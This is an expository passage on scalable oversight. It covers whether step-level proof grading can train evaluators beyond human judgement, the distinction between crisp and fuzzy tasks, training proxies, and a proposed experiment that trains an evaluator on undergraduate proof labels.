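A defender of the method can reply that people only need to judge correctly the kinds of step found in easy problems, because a deductive proof is sound if every step is. This is the best reason to expect the method to work beyond human grading ability, and it explains why mathematics is a favourable case. The argument is weaker when hard problems require new kinds of step, or when the error is a missing case. Even when judging individual steps, ProcessBench's experts agreed less as the problems got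 harder.

The reply is even weaker outside mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues (May 2026) call proving a theorem a "crisp" task because experts can reliably agree on whether a proof is correct. They call tasks without clear marking criteria, which are common in AI safety research, "fuzzy". Breaking a fuzzy task into steps leaves some that still need difficult judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Combining the steps is also harder than in a proof. Ten papers might each suggest that a system is safe, but if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, together they provide little more evidence than one.

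Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to mark. If the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model could learn a lot about honesty from the proxy, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, training on them may not help. They also doubt that training on more and more checkable tasks will be enough. Models have become good at writing, a fuzzy task, but people can judge writing well enough to give useful feedback.

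They see two ways to justify relying on a proxy. Researchers could develop a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises, or find a better way to evaluate the true task. A better evaluation would also let them train on the true task directly, though using the proxy might still take fewer resources.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Proof grading is well suited to this. Undergraduates could label the proofs they feel able to judge, and an evaluator could train on those labels alone. The most informative test would use harder proofs that the undergraduates accept but experts or Lean can show to be wrong. If the evaluator rejects most of them while still accepting sound proofs of similar difficulty, it has learned to judge validity better than the undergraduates can. If it accepts them, it has learned the undergraduates'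 mistakes, even if it grades easy proofs very accurately.
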